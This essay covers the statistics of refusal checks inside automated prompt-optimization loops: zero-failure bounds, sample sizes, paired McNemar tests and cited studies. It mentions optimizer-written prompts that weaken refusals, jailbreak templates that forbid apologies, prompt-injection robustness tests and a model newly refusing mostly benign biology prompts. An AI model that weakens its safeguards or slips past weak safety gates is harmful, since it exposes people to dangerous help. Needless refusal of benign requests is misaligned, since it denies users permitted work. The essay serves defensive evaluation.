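# Statistical power of refusal-rate checks inside prompt optimization loops

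## How a refusal check works inside a prompt optimization loop

Prompt optimization is the automated search for better instructions to a language model. Most applications built on a language model put the same text before every user's request to set out the task, the form of the answer and the developer's rules. Changing this text can raise accuracy considerably without changing the model. People used to revise it by hand, through trial and error. With a prompt optimizer, a language model writes many versions of the text, a program scores each one on example tasks, and the optimizer keeps the ones that score well.

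The prompt being optimized also affects which requests the model refuses. A line such as "always give a complete answer" may raise a task score but also make the model less likely to refuse requests for help with a poison or a fraud. Runs of the optimizer GEPA have altered safety behaviour in practice. Some operators therefore add a refusal check to the loop. They test each new version of the prompt on a set of harmful requests, usually a few dozen, and discard the version if the model refuses too few of them.

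### One turn of the loop

Each turn starts from the incumbent, the prompt currently in use. A language model reads it, often along with transcripts of failed tasks, and writes a candidate to replace it. The loop runs the candidate on a set of task items and records a score, then runs it on the harmful requests and counts the refusals. A rule called the gate uses these results to accept or reject the candidate. If the candidate is accepted, it becomes the incumbent for the next turn. Otherwise, the old incumbent stays.

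Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, find the same pattern, without the harmful requests, across systems that rewrite their own prompts, memories, tools or code. These systems make a change, measure it on a limited set of tasks, and keep it if it beats the version it would replace. This crude comparison is the usual rule for accepting a change, and ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, points out that a long run may apply it hundreds of times to the same small set of items.

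GEPA and MIPROv2, the two optimizers described below, have no separate refusal step. Each maximizes a single number, computed by a function the operator supplies. An operator who cares about refusals can include them in that number or add a separate gate. Including them in the number lets gains elsewhere offset a loss in refusals. For example, a privacy benchmark in the GEPA paper adds response quality and a penalty for leaking personal information, so a large enough gain in quality can outweigh a leak. A separate gate prevents this, provided it can detect the loss.

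### What GEPA and MIPROv2 return

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan et al., 2025) describes an optimizer that keeps a pool of candidate prompts instead of a single incumbent. Each turn, GEPA draws a parent from the pool and runs it on a minibatch, a small random batch of training items. A language model then uses the transcripts, scores and any written feedback to identify what went wrong and rewrite the instruction. GEPA runs the new candidate on the same minibatch. If the candidate's average score beats the parent's, GEPA adds it to the pool and scores it on the full validation set. Otherwise, GEPA drops it.

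To encourage variety, GEPA draws parents from the candidates that have the best score on at least one validation item, excluding any that another candidate dominates. Candidates that lead on more items are more likely to be drawn. This sampling is used only for exploration. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average score on the validation set, which therefore serves as a selection set. Hu and Tang found that this score tends to be higher than the candidate's accuracy on fresh items.

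MIPROv2 searches for the best combination of instructions and worked examples from a fixed set of candidates. It follows the same outline as its predecessor, MIPRO, which Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*. A language model writes a batch of instructions at the outset, and the optimizer collects sets of worked examples that can go into the prompt with them. A statistical model then predicts from past scores which combination is worth trying next, and each trial scores one combination on a minibatch. At regular intervals, the optimizer runs the combination with the best average so far on the full validation set. The default interval is five steps in DSPy, the software framework that includes both optimizers. MIPROv2 returns the combination that did best on the full set.

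MIPROv2 can only return a combination that has had a full evaluation, so a refusal check run at full evaluation covers every possible winner while testing perhaps a fifth of the trials. In GEPA, any member of the pool can win, so the same coverage requires checking the whole pool.

Typical sizes, from the papers and the documentation:

| | GEPA | MIPRO and MIPROv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Minibatch | 3 items (Agrawal and colleagues) | 35 items by default (DSPy) |
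| Full scoring set | 45 to 300 items (Agrawal and colleagues) | 75 to 500 items (Opsahl-Ong and colleagues) |
| Candidates | pools of 9 to 91 at one budget (Hu and Tang) | 10 to 70 per module (Opsahl-Ong and colleagues) |
| Runs of the system in one search | 1,839 to 7,051 (Agrawal and colleagues) | 2,270 to 6,926 (Agrawal and colleagues) |

A "module" is one step of a program that calls the model several times. Each module has its own menu of candidates, so the number of possible combinations is much larger than 70. The longest searches by Opsahl-Ong and colleagues ran about 300 minibatch trials. DSPy's *GEPA in depth* lists light, medium and heavy presets that plan for only 6, 12 and 18 candidates, or roughly 1,330 to 2,045 scored runs on a two-module task with 100 examples.

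With the same optimizer and the same budget of 2,250 scored runs, Hu and Tang got a pool of 9 programs using 256 validation items and a pool of 91 using 16. Measuring each candidate on more items leaves fewer runs for finding others, and DSPy's official advice leans toward finding more candidates. The advice for GEPA users is to supply the smallest validation set that still matches the task. If they supply none, DSPy scores candidates on the training items and warns about overfitting. DSPy's general guidance is that 30 examples can already be of substantial value, though users should aim for 300.

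The number of model runs required also limits refusal checks. Testing 100 candidates on 50 harmful requests each takes 5,000 runs, more than many of these searches use for everything else. This helps explain why operators stop at a few dozen requests.

### What the check counts

A prompt's refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses when given that prompt. The failure rate is one minus the refusal rate. An automatic detector, in some studies a simple keyword search, identifies refusals.

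A response that fails the refusal check is not always harmful, though for some models nearly every failure is. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, sent 50 harmful chemistry requests to four GPT models, both on their own and inside scientific agent systems. A keyword detector counted explicit refusals, and separate language-model judges decided whether a response gave real harmful help. GPT-5.2 on its own refused 98.7% of the plain requests and gave harmful help on 1.3%. These two rates add up to 100%, but they need not do so for other models.

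GPT-6-Luna is an exception to this pattern. It refused 46.0% of the same requests, but the judges found harmful help in only 2.7% of its responses. At least half of its responses were therefore neither detected refusals nor harmful successes. Such responses can be incomplete or technically wrong, though the totals do not show how often each happened. When the researchers put the same model inside DrugAgent, a drug-discovery system, its refusal rate fell to 8.7% while harmful success stayed low, at 1.3%. A refusal check would flag this change even though a check on harmful success would not.

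Both readings would be accurate. Lee and colleagues doubt that technical errors will keep preventing harm as models improve, which is a fair reason to watch refusals even where little harm gets through. But a drop in refusals measures the loss of a safeguard, and the harm that follows has to be measured separately.

### A running example

Suppose the incumbent fails on 1% of harmful requests, close to GPT-5.2's figure above. The optimizer tries 100 candidates, and 80 of them are as safe as the incumbent. The other 20 are degraded candidates, meaning their true failure rate, 3%, is higher than the operator tolerates. The loop runs each candidate on 50 harmful requests and passes it only if the model refuses all 50.

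The numbers are invented, but the table shows that they are not extreme. A 3% failure rate means 3,000 failures on 100,000 harmful requests, compared with 1,000 for the incumbent.

The 1% and 3% are true failure rates, the rates one would find by running the prompt on an endless supply of harmful requests of the relevant kind. The check estimates the true rate with a measured rate, the number of failures divided by the number of requests. With 50 requests, the measured rate can only be a multiple of 2%, so it can never be exactly 1% or 3%. On average, an acceptable candidate fails 0.5 requests out of 50 and a degraded one fails 1.5, a difference small enough for chance to obscure.

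A confidence interval expresses the uncertainty due to chance as a range around the measured rate. The method for computing a 95% interval produces ranges that contain the true rate at least 95% of the time over many repetitions of the check. For one failure in 50 requests, the standard exact method gives a range from 0.05% to 10.6%. That range includes the incumbent's rate, the degraded rate, and rates three times as high as the degraded rate.

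A false pass occurs when the gate accepts a degraded candidate, and a false rejection occurs when it rejects an acceptable one. If the requests behave like independent draws, a degraded candidate gets through all 50 without a failure with probability 0.97⁵⁰, or about 22%. A single failure is enough for rejection, so the gate rejects an acceptable candidate with probability 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%.

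### Two opposite defaults

Statisticians usually frame such decisions as hypothesis tests. A test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that is rejected only if the data would be very surprising if it were true. The significance level, 5% by convention, caps the probability of rejecting the null when it is true. Power is the probability of rejecting the null when it is false. A refusal check can use either of two claims as the null, and readers need to know which one was used to interpret what the significance level and power mean for safety.

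The gate can use either of two null hypotheses. Under "no drop unless shown", the null is that the candidate prompt is at least as safe as the incumbent, and the gate rejects the candidate only on evidence of a loss. Under "unsafe unless shown safe", the null is that the candidate is degraded, and the gate accepts it only on evidence that it is not.

Each of these can replace the refuse-everything rule in the running example, one at a time, with the same 50 requests and 5% significance level.

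Under "no drop unless shown", the null hypothesis is a failure rate of at most 1%. A candidate at exactly 1% fails two or more requests about 9% of the time, which is too often for a 5% test, so the gate rejects a candidate only after three or more failures. A degraded candidate produces two or fewer failures, and is therefore accepted, 81% of the time. The gate's power to detect the loss of refusals is only 19%.

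Under "unsafe unless shown safe", the null hypothesis is a failure rate of 3% or more. A candidate with a failure rate of exactly 3% has a 22% chance of refusing all 50 prompts, so even a perfect result isn't enough to reject the null at the 5% level. The gate therefore has zero power to certify a safe prompt and rejects every candidate, including the 80 good ones.

With the same requests and the same nominal 5% error rate, one gate therefore accepts four in five degraded candidates, while the other accepts no candidates. With no harmful requests to test, the permissive default ("no drop unless shown") would accept every candidate and the strict default ("unsafe unless shown safe") would reject every candidate. The 5% limits false rejections under the permissive default and false passes under the strict one. An operator who reports that "the safety set showed no significant regression" has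 chosen the permissive default, perhaps without noticing, and a smaller safety set makes a real regression less likely to reach significance.

ZayxShawn uses the reject-by-default version for task accuracy. The null is that the candidate is no better than the incumbent, and if the evaluation items run out before the evidence is strong enough, the incumbent stays. For each candidate, this caps the chance of committing a useless change. It does not guarantee power, as the paper acknowledges, so a real improvement can be rejected, which for accuracy is mostly a missed opportunity. Applying the idea to refusals also requires a different null, because a candidate can be acceptable without refusing more than the incumbent, as long as it does not refuse much less.

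In the running example, a candidate passes only if it refuses all 50 harmful requests. As a test of the claim that a candidate fails on 3% or more, this rule has a significance level of 22%. To lower that to 5%, the operator would need more harmful requests, because refusing all 50 is already the strictest possible requirement.

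## What a clean result on a small set of harmful requests proves

The number of extra requests comes from the same formula as the 22% figure. A candidate with true failure rate p passes a zero-failure rule on n independent requests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

To hold false passes to some level β, the operator needs (1 − p)ⁿ to be no larger than β. Taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln(β) / ln(1 − p).

For a 3% candidate and β = 5%, this comes to 98.4, so the check needs 99 requests. The longer list also gives good candidates more chances to fail. A 1% candidate refuses all 99 requests only about 37% of the time, down from about 60% with 50 requests, so the gate now rejects nearly two thirds of the acceptable prompts that the optimizer writes. As long as one failure means rejection, reducing false passes increases false rejections.

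### The upper bound after zero failures

The formula also works in reverse. After a clean result, the operator can ask which failure rates would have made that result unlikely. The 95% upper bound u is the rate at which a clean sheet would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05, so u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 50 requests, u is 5.8%. A perfect score therefore leaves room for a prompt that fails on one harmful request in 18.

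A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same answer. It sets u to 3/n, which is 6% for 50 requests. The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small u, the logarithm of 1 − u is close to −u. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to apply the rule whenever they read a report of zero complications in a series of more than 30 patients.

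The Clopper–Pearson bound extends the exact calculation to any number of failures. After k failures, it is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would occur 5% of the time. One failure in 50 gives a bound of 9.1%. The 10.6% quoted earlier for the same result is the upper end of a two-sided interval, which allows 2.5% at each end rather than 5% at the upper end alone. An operator who only worries that the failure rate is too high can use the one-sided bound, but should report that it is one-sided.

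A gate can use this bound by accepting a candidate only if the bound is below the tolerated rate. For a limit of 3% and no failures, this gives the same 99-request rule: 98 clean requests give a bound of 3.01%, and 99 give 2.98%. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports a zero count this way. Its evaluation procedure raised no false signals on 20 test components, and the paper reports an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-positive rate, under a tolerance of 20% fixed beforehand, rather than a rate of zero.

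The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a contrast agent for X-ray imaging that caused no serious reactions in its first 167 patients. The old agent was known to cause them in 0.15% of patients. The rule of three gives a bound of 1.8% for the new agent, twelve times the old rate, yet nothing in the data suggests that the new agent is worse. Starting from a prior centred on the old rate, with a 95% chance that the new rate was under 0.75%, the paper combines it with the clean record and gets an expected rate of 0.022%. The result depends heavily on the prior. Even priors meant to be neutral gave upper limits from almost zero to 1.8%.

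They also show that a cautious upper bound can mislead when it is used in a further calculation. One author's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for certain metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the upper bound as the test's false-positive rate lowered the estimated chance that she had the disorder from about 5% to about 2%. An operator can make the same mistake in a prompt loop. If the incumbent refuses all 50 requests and the operator records the upper bound of 5.8% as its failure rate, a candidate that fails on 5% will look like an improvement.

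### Why the usual error bar fails here

Most published error bars on model evaluations use the normal approximation, which gives an interval of the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The standard error is √(r(1 − r)/n), where r is the measured failure rate and n is the number of requests. When r is zero, the standard error is also zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, so 50 refusals out of 50 appear to prove a failure rate of exactly 0%. With one failure in 50, the interval runs from −1.9% to 5.9%, which includes impossible negative rates and stops well below the exact upper limit.

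Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested normal-approximation intervals on simulated evaluations with known true accuracy. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation for large samples.) With 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. Those accuracies were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and coverage is worse for refusal checks, where the true rate is near one end of that range. If a prompt has a true failure rate of 3% and the check uses 50 requests, the normal interval contains the true rate only 78% of the time. At a true failure rate of 1%, that drops to about 39%, because the most common result is zero failures, and the interval computed from zero failures never contains the true rate.

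Coverage improves unevenly as the sample grows. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) found that for a true rate of 0.5%, coverage climbs to 94.5% at 591 observations, then drops to 79.2% at 592. It drops because the interval around a single failure, which occurs 15% of the time, now falls just short of 0.5%.

Other methods give sensible answers. After no failures in 50 requests, the one-sided 95% upper limits are:

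| Method | Upper limit |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% |
| Wilson | 5.1% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely beforehand | 5.7% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 5.8% |
| Rule of three | 6.0% |

The Wilson method still relies on a normal approximation, but it calculates the standard error from each rate under consideration instead of the measured one. Bowyer and colleagues and Brown and colleagues prefer it to Clopper–Pearson, which guarantees at least 95% coverage and usually delivers more, but gives wider intervals. Their advice is good for describing a model's accuracy, but the guarantee is worth having in a safety gate, because a prompt whose true non-refusal rate equals the Wilson limit of 5.1% would refuse all 50 requests about 7% of the time, not 5%. The difference is small, and either method is far better than reporting only the measured rate of zero.

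### Allowing a few failures

Factories met the problem of rejecting good candidates long ago, when they had to decide whether to accept a shipment after inspecting a sample. An acceptance plan has two numbers, the sample size n and the number of defects c that the inspector will let pass. The chance of acceptance is the probability of c or fewer failures:

P(accept) = Σ (from d = 0 to c) of [n! / (d!(n − d)!)] pᵈ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵈ.

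The designer picks a good rate that should usually pass and a bad rate that should rarely pass, then looks for a sample size n and a number of allowed failures c that meet both requirements. Allowing more failures without enlarging the sample doesn't help, because it also makes the bad rate more likely to pass. *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, from the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, describes a plan that inspects 52 items and allows up to three defects. This plan accepts a shipment with 3% defects 93% of the time.

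For the running example, the bad rate is 3%, the good rate is 1%, and the false-pass limit is 5%. The smallest sample for each number of allowed failures is:

| Failures allowed | Requests needed | 3% candidate passes | 1% candidate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 4.9% | 37% |
| 1 | 157 | 4.9% | 53% |
| 2 | 208 | 5.0% | 65% |
| 3 | 257 | 4.9% | 74% |
| 4 | 303 | 5.0% | 81% |

With 303 requests, an acceptable candidate fails about three on average and a degraded one about nine. A cut-off at four separates them fairly well, but no cut-off can do that with 50 requests.

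The textbook normal approximation gives 332 requests for 5% false passes and 80% acceptance. This is close to the exact answer, but a gate with 332 requests misses one of the two targets. If it allows four failures, a candidate with a true failure rate of 1% passes only 76% of the time. If it allows five, a candidate with a true failure rate of 3% passes 6.6% of the time. A'Hern (2001), in *Sample size tables for exact single-stage phase II designs*, warned of similar anomalies in cancer trials. A trial planned with the approximation can meet its success criterion even though the final confidence interval still includes the rate it was meant to rule out. A computer can search the exact formula in a moment, so there is little reason to use the approximation for more than a first guess.

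The main obstacle is the number of runs required. Checking a single candidate on 303 requests takes more than a fifth of the runs in DSPy's lightest GEPA preset.

### Rarer failures and the evidential ceiling

A 3% tolerance is lenient for serious harms. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies the zero-failure formula to lower rates and to the public test sets that developers use for red-teaming, which means probing a model with hostile requests. The table shows the chance that a system with a given failure rate produces no failures, which Kaur calls the false-certification probability. The 50-request column and the 3% row add to Kaur's figures using the same formula.

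| True failure rate | 50 requests | 250 | 520 | 2,100 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 21.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1% | 60.5% | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 95.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 99.5% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests, has 520 items, and the largest set Kaur reviewed has 2,100. If a system fails on 1% of harmful requests, a check needs 299 of them to keep the chance of a clean result below 5%, and AdvBench is large enough for that. If the failure rate is 0.1%, the check needs 2,995 requests, more than any of these sets contains. Kaur concludes that benchmarks are adequate for common failures but not for rare ones, and that one can calculate in advance which case applies. These sample sizes are for setting a limit on one system's failure rate,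 and showing a difference between two systems takes many more requests.

Kaur also measures how far a result should move someone's opinion by dividing the probability of the result if the system is bad by its probability if the system is good. For a clean result on 50 requests in the running example, that is 0.218/0.605, or 0.36. Before the check, 20 of the 100 candidates are degraded, so the odds that a given one is degraded are 1 to 4. Multiplying by 0.36 makes the odds about 1 to 11, which lowers the probability from 20% to about 8%.

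A clean result is the strongest evidence for safety that those 50 requests can provide. Kaur calls this the evidential ceiling of the test, and rescoring or averaging the recorded results cannot raise it. A more sensitive detector can raise it, because it changes which responses count as failures. In the running example, cutting the odds tenfold would take 113 clean requests.

How far the odds of a degraded candidate must fall depends on how much is lost from each kind of mistake. Under Kaur's rule, the operator should accept a candidate when those odds are no higher than the loss from a false rejection divided by the loss from a false pass. An operator who considers a false pass 100 times as bad as a false rejection needs odds of 1 to 100, which takes 158 clean requests. Only about 20% of the 1% candidates would pass all 158.

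A clean result is very weak evidence about rare failures. If none of 520 requests produces a failure, the odds that the failure rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% fall by only 23%. Even a clean result on 100,000 requests can't halve the odds of one rate against another half its size if the higher rate is below about 0.0014%. Below that rate, Kaur thinks developers should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

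### When one failure tells more than a clean sheet

A single failure feels like stronger evidence than any number of refusals. Kaur shows that this is true only below a certain failure rate. If the good rate is r times the bad rate, exactly one failure in n requests multiplies the odds by

(1/r) × [(1 − bad rate)/(1 − good rate)]ⁿ⁻¹.

When a system fails on one of n harmful requests, the failure is evidence against it and the n − 1 refusals are evidence for it. The net evidence against the system is as strong as the evidence for it from a clean result when the bad failure rate is about ln(1/r)/(2n(1 − r)), where r is the good failure rate divided by the bad one. For 520 requests and r = 1/2, that rate is 0.13%. At lower bad rates, one failure is stronger evidence than a clean result, by a factor of 1.7 at 0.1% and about 26 at 0.01%.

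Above the crossing point, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure. In Kaur's main example, a bad rate of 1%, it is 1.4 times as strong. But both results point to the safer system at that rate, because a system that fails 1% of the time should fail about five times in 520 requests. Kaur's formula implies the same for any bad rate above twice the crossing point.

For 50 requests and a good rate one third of the bad one, the crossing is at about 1.6%, below the running example's 3%. At 3%, one failure multiplies the odds that a candidate is degraded by only 1.10, because a 3% candidate fails exactly once in 50 about 34% of the time and a 1% candidate about 31% of the time. The refuse-everything gate still rejects any candidate with one failure, and most of its false rejections come from this case.

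Kaur's calculations assume that the requests are approximately independent. Requests written from a common template tend to fail together, which makes a clean result more likely at any given failure rate and therefore weaker evidence that the rate is low.

### Harder requests

Without enlarging the sample, an operator can make a clean result stronger evidence by choosing requests on which good and bad systems differ more in how often they fail. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that on a list of borderline requests an acceptable prompt fails 5% of the time and a degraded one 20%. A gate that allows up to five failures in 50 would accept the degraded prompt 4.8% of the time and the acceptable one 96% of the time. Those 50 requests would be a better test than the 303 ordinary ones above.

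But someone has to know those two rates. Kaur recommends using a positive control, a system known to have the fault, to measure how often the test exposes it. In a prompt loop, that could be a deliberately weakened prompt. Using difficult requests is not enough, because if good and bad prompts both fail on 90% of them, the results can't be used to tell the prompts apart. A prompt weakened by hand may also fail differently from one produced by an optimizer.

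### The bound covers only the kind of request tested

The most serious objection to all these bounds is that they describe the failure rate only on requests like those in the test set. Suppose a candidate prompt contains the line "treat coursework questions as legitimate", and the test set consists of blunt requests with no cover story. The candidate may refuse every one of them and still help anyone who mentions a chemistry class. If a tenth of real harmful requests use that excuse, the failure rate in use could be 10%, and testing 30,000 more blunt requests would not reveal it.

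Kaur makes the general point that, without some assumption linking the test requests to real ones, a clean result puts no limit on failures in deployment. To see how much the two might differ, Kaur compared AdvBench and another public set, HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from real users of chat models. The benchmark requests resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the user queries. As Kaur acknowledges, this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the user queries were mostly ordinary and harmful requests should look different from ordinary traffic. A comparison with real attacks would be more useful, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

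The bound is still useful despite this objection, but it should be reported with the population it covers. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* does this by stating that its limit does not extend to classes of component that it never tested. Someone running a refusal check can do the same by listing the categories of harm and styles of request, and drawing test items at random within each. Fifty requests spread over five categories leave only ten in each, and ten refusals out of ten give an upper bound of 26% on the failure rate for that category. Ruling out a 3% failure rate in every category, at 95% confidence for each, would take 99 requests per category, all refused, or 495 in total.

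## Detecting a drop in refusals against the current prompt

A fixed limit on the failure rate suits an operator who can name the highest rate they would tolerate. Many operators can't, but they have a current prompt that they consider safe enough and want to know whether a candidate refuses less. They must then measure the current prompt too, and the chance error in its rate adds to the chance error in the candidate's.

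### Separate requests for each prompt

Suppose the operator draws n harmful requests for the incumbent and another n for the candidate, and p₁ and p₂ are the true failure rates of the two prompts. The number of requests needed for each prompt is

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The normal curve gives z_α = 1.645 for a one-sided significance level of 5% and z_β = 0.842 for 80% power to detect the drop. The term in square brackets adds the chance variation in the two samples. Because the formula divides by the squared difference, small drops take much larger samples to detect.

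| True refusal rates, incumbent and candidate | Requests per prompt |
|---|---|
| 99.5% and 99% | 3,679 |
| 99% and 98% | 1,824 |
| 99% and 97% | 603 |
| 99% and 95% | 222 |
| 95% and 90% | 341 |

In the third row, which is the running example, comparing one candidate with the incumbent takes 1,206 runs, nearly as many as the lightest GEPA preset allots to a whole search. Reusing the incumbent's results for later candidates saves only some of these runs. Even if the operator knew the incumbent's rate exactly, the formula would still require 450 requests on each candidate, because most of the chance variation comes from the prompt that fails more often.

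When the number of test items is fixed, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) suggests solving the formula for the minimum detectable difference, then deciding whether the evaluation is worth running. With 50 requests per prompt and a 99% refusal rate under the current prompt, the minimum detectable drop is about 12.5 points. The model would have to fail to refuse roughly 13.5% of harmful requests under the candidate prompt for the check to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

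Public test sets are larger than that but can still be too small. Kaur simulated comparisons between a model that fails on 1% of requests and one that fails on 0.5%, using the sizes of eight evaluation suites. The comparisons detected the difference 22.6% of the time at AdvBench's size and 18.7% at HarmBench's (400 requests), with a range from 14.9% for XSTest (250 prompts) to 59.3% for SafetyBench (2,100). Reaching 80% takes about 3,679 prompts per model, or 4,670 with a two-sided test. At a failure rate of 8%, half of the suites had enough power. These results reflect sample sizes and assumed failure rates, and the suites don't all measure the same thing. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe ones that test for needless refusal, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice quiz.

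### The same requests for both prompts

Kaur's 3,679 matches the formula above, which treats the two sets of results as independent. A loop usually runs both prompts on the same list, and that allows a better comparison. Each request then falls into one of four groups:

| | Candidate refuses | Candidate does not refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Incumbent refuses** | a | b (losses) |
| **Incumbent does not refuse** | c (gains) | d |

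The losses and gains are the discordant pairs, and the measured drop in the refusal rate is (b − c)/n. Requests refused under both prompts or under neither provide no information about which prompt leads to more refusals.

McNemar's test uses only b and c. If the two prompts are equally safe, each discordant pair is as likely to be a loss as a gain, like a coin toss. The exact one-sided p-value is the probability of at least b heads in b + c tosses:

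p = Σ (from k = b to b + c) of [(b + c)! / (k!(b + c − k)!)] / 2ᵇ⁺ᶜ.

With no gains, four losses give a p-value of 1/16, or 6.3%, and five give 3.1%. A result therefore needs at least five losses to be significant at the 5% level, however long the list of requests. In the running example, a degraded candidate fails on five or more of 50 requests only 1.7% of the time, so the test's power to detect the drop is at most 1.7%. The earlier rule, which rejected a candidate after three failures, had 19% power because it treated the incumbent's 1% failure rate as known.

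The exact test is also stricter than it needs to be. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared it with several alternatives and preferred a "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. With this version, four losses and no gains give a p-value of 3.1% and become significant. Under the permissive default, the exact test's extra strictness lets more degraded candidates through.

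The exact p-value depends only on b and c, so *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026), a study of refusals in models that accept images, reports both counts beside every test to let readers recompute the p-value. Readers could not recompute it from the refusal totals for each prompt alone.

Pairing also requires a result from both prompts on every request. Khan and colleagues (2026, *Enmo Safety*) ran a loop at Intel that edits a model's safety prompt and filters, and tests each edit on about 90 items. A platform error once lost one row, so the gate compared 1 failure in 89 with 1 failure in 90, counted the difference as a rise in the failure rate, and rejected the edit. The team then changed the gate to compare only the items scored under both versions.

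### How much pairing saves

The paired sample size depends on ψ, the share of requests on which the two prompts disagree, as well as on the drop δ:

n = [z_α√ψ + z_β√(ψ − δ²)]² / δ².

*Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study*, which concerns medical tests given to the same patients, sets out the range that ψ can take. It can't be smaller than δ, which is its value when every failure of the better test is also a failure of the worse one. At the other end is the value for two tests that fail independently. For prompts, the range gives these sizes, again at one-sided 5% and 80% power:

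| Refusal rates | Candidate repeats all the incumbent's failures | Candidate repeats half of them | Independent failures | Separate requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% and 98% | 617 | 1,235 | 1,828 | 1,824 |
| 99% and 97% | 308 | 462 | 607 | 603 |
| 95% and 90% | 122 | 246 | 345 | 341 |

The last two columns differ slightly only because the formulas use different approximations. Pairing does not reduce the number of requests needed if the two prompts fail on unrelated requests, but it cuts that number by half to two thirds if the candidate fails on every request the incumbent fails on and some others. The exact test needs somewhat more requests than the table shows. For the first entry in the running example's row, it needs 335 instead of 308.

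In real comparisons, the changed outcomes can all go in one direction or split almost evenly between the two. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave successive versions of Claude Opus the same 141 biology prompts. Between versions 4.6 and 4.7, 23 prompts went from answered to refused and none went the other way. Most of those 23 were benign, so the change was no gain in safety. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) compared refusals with and without tools and found changes in both directions for every model and test set. On one set, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 228 refusals when it used tools and gained 96. On another, Kimi-K2.5 lost 236 and gained 192, a net loss of 44 from 428 changed outcomes.

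A rewritten system prompt may change few or many refusal decisions, so a pilot run is worthwhile. The operator can count b and c for a few early candidates and use (b + c)/n as ψ in the formula. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) points out that the minimum detectable difference grows with the square root of ψ, so it can differ between pairs of systems even on the same test set. Testing a candidate that changes one line may take far fewer requests than testing a complete rewrite.

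Standard sample-size calculators make it easy to underestimate how many items a paired comparison needs. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) tried five of them on a comparison that needed about 1,028 items. With three of the tools, a user who multiplies the output for one group by one minus the correlation between the two systems gets half the right number, because the difference between two systems varies more than either system's score alone. The tools' outputs are correct for what they calculate, but paired data needs a different calculation.

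### SafeStart's paired design and its rerun noise

In *SafeStart*, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) applied the paired design to a change in how a model runs rather than in its prompt. They studied mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text through a few of many sub-networks called experts. Running fewer experts makes such a model faster, and they tested whether it also weakens refusals. They compared each modified model with the original on the same 472 harmful requests, each presented plainly and inside two jailbreak templates, which are wrappers that discourage refusal. An automatic judge labelled every response safe or harmful, so the counts measure harmful answers rather than refusals.

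Modifying Qwen1.5-MoE raised its share of harmful responses from 46.6% to 65.0% under a template that forbids apologies and disclaimers. The modification turned 101 responses from safe to harmful, and the net rise implies that it turned 14 from harmful to safe. On plain requests, it changed 28 labels, compared with 9 when the unmodified model was rerun. The 28 changes were split evenly between the two directions, so an operator comparing only the totals would have seen no difference.

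Even when a model always picks its most likely next word, running requests in batches on a graphics processor isn't perfectly reproducible, which also affects prompt loops. The team reran each of seven original models four times with the requests in a different order. Across the 84 resulting comparisons, up to 12.5% of labels flipped, but the net change never exceeded 2.75 points. Four of the 84 McNemar tests were significant at the 5% level, against 4.2 expected by chance.

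So McNemar's test worked well despite this kind of noise, because random flips go in both directions and roughly cancel. But every random flip adds to ψ, and a larger ψ increases the number of requests needed to detect a given drop.

### "No significant drop" is not evidence of safety

With tests this weak, most real drops will fail to reach significance. Imran Ahamed's post *Does DSPy prompt optimization weaken adversarial robustness?* (2026) is an extreme case. It measured resistance to prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in the material an agent reads, and reported that optimization cut security from 80% to 60% on the harder of two attacks. Each figure came from five user tasks and one injection task, so security fell from four cases out of five to three. That is the smallest drop five cases can show, and a single discordant pair gives a one-sided p-value of 50%. Five tasks were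 too few to establish a 20-point drop or rule one out. After two more runs with different random seeds, Ahamed withdrew the post's ranking of the optimizers and called the fall in security suggestive.

Khan and colleagues ran into this problem at a more realistic size when they took a safety prompt that their loop had developed on Claude Haiku 4.5 and tried it on GPT-5.3-Codex. Across all the attack items, the new prompt and its filters fixed 4 and broke 10 (two-sided p = 0.18). A gate that rejects only on a significant drop would have accepted the change, even though the success rate of harmful requests rose from 1.3% (1 of 75) to 10.7% (8 of 75).

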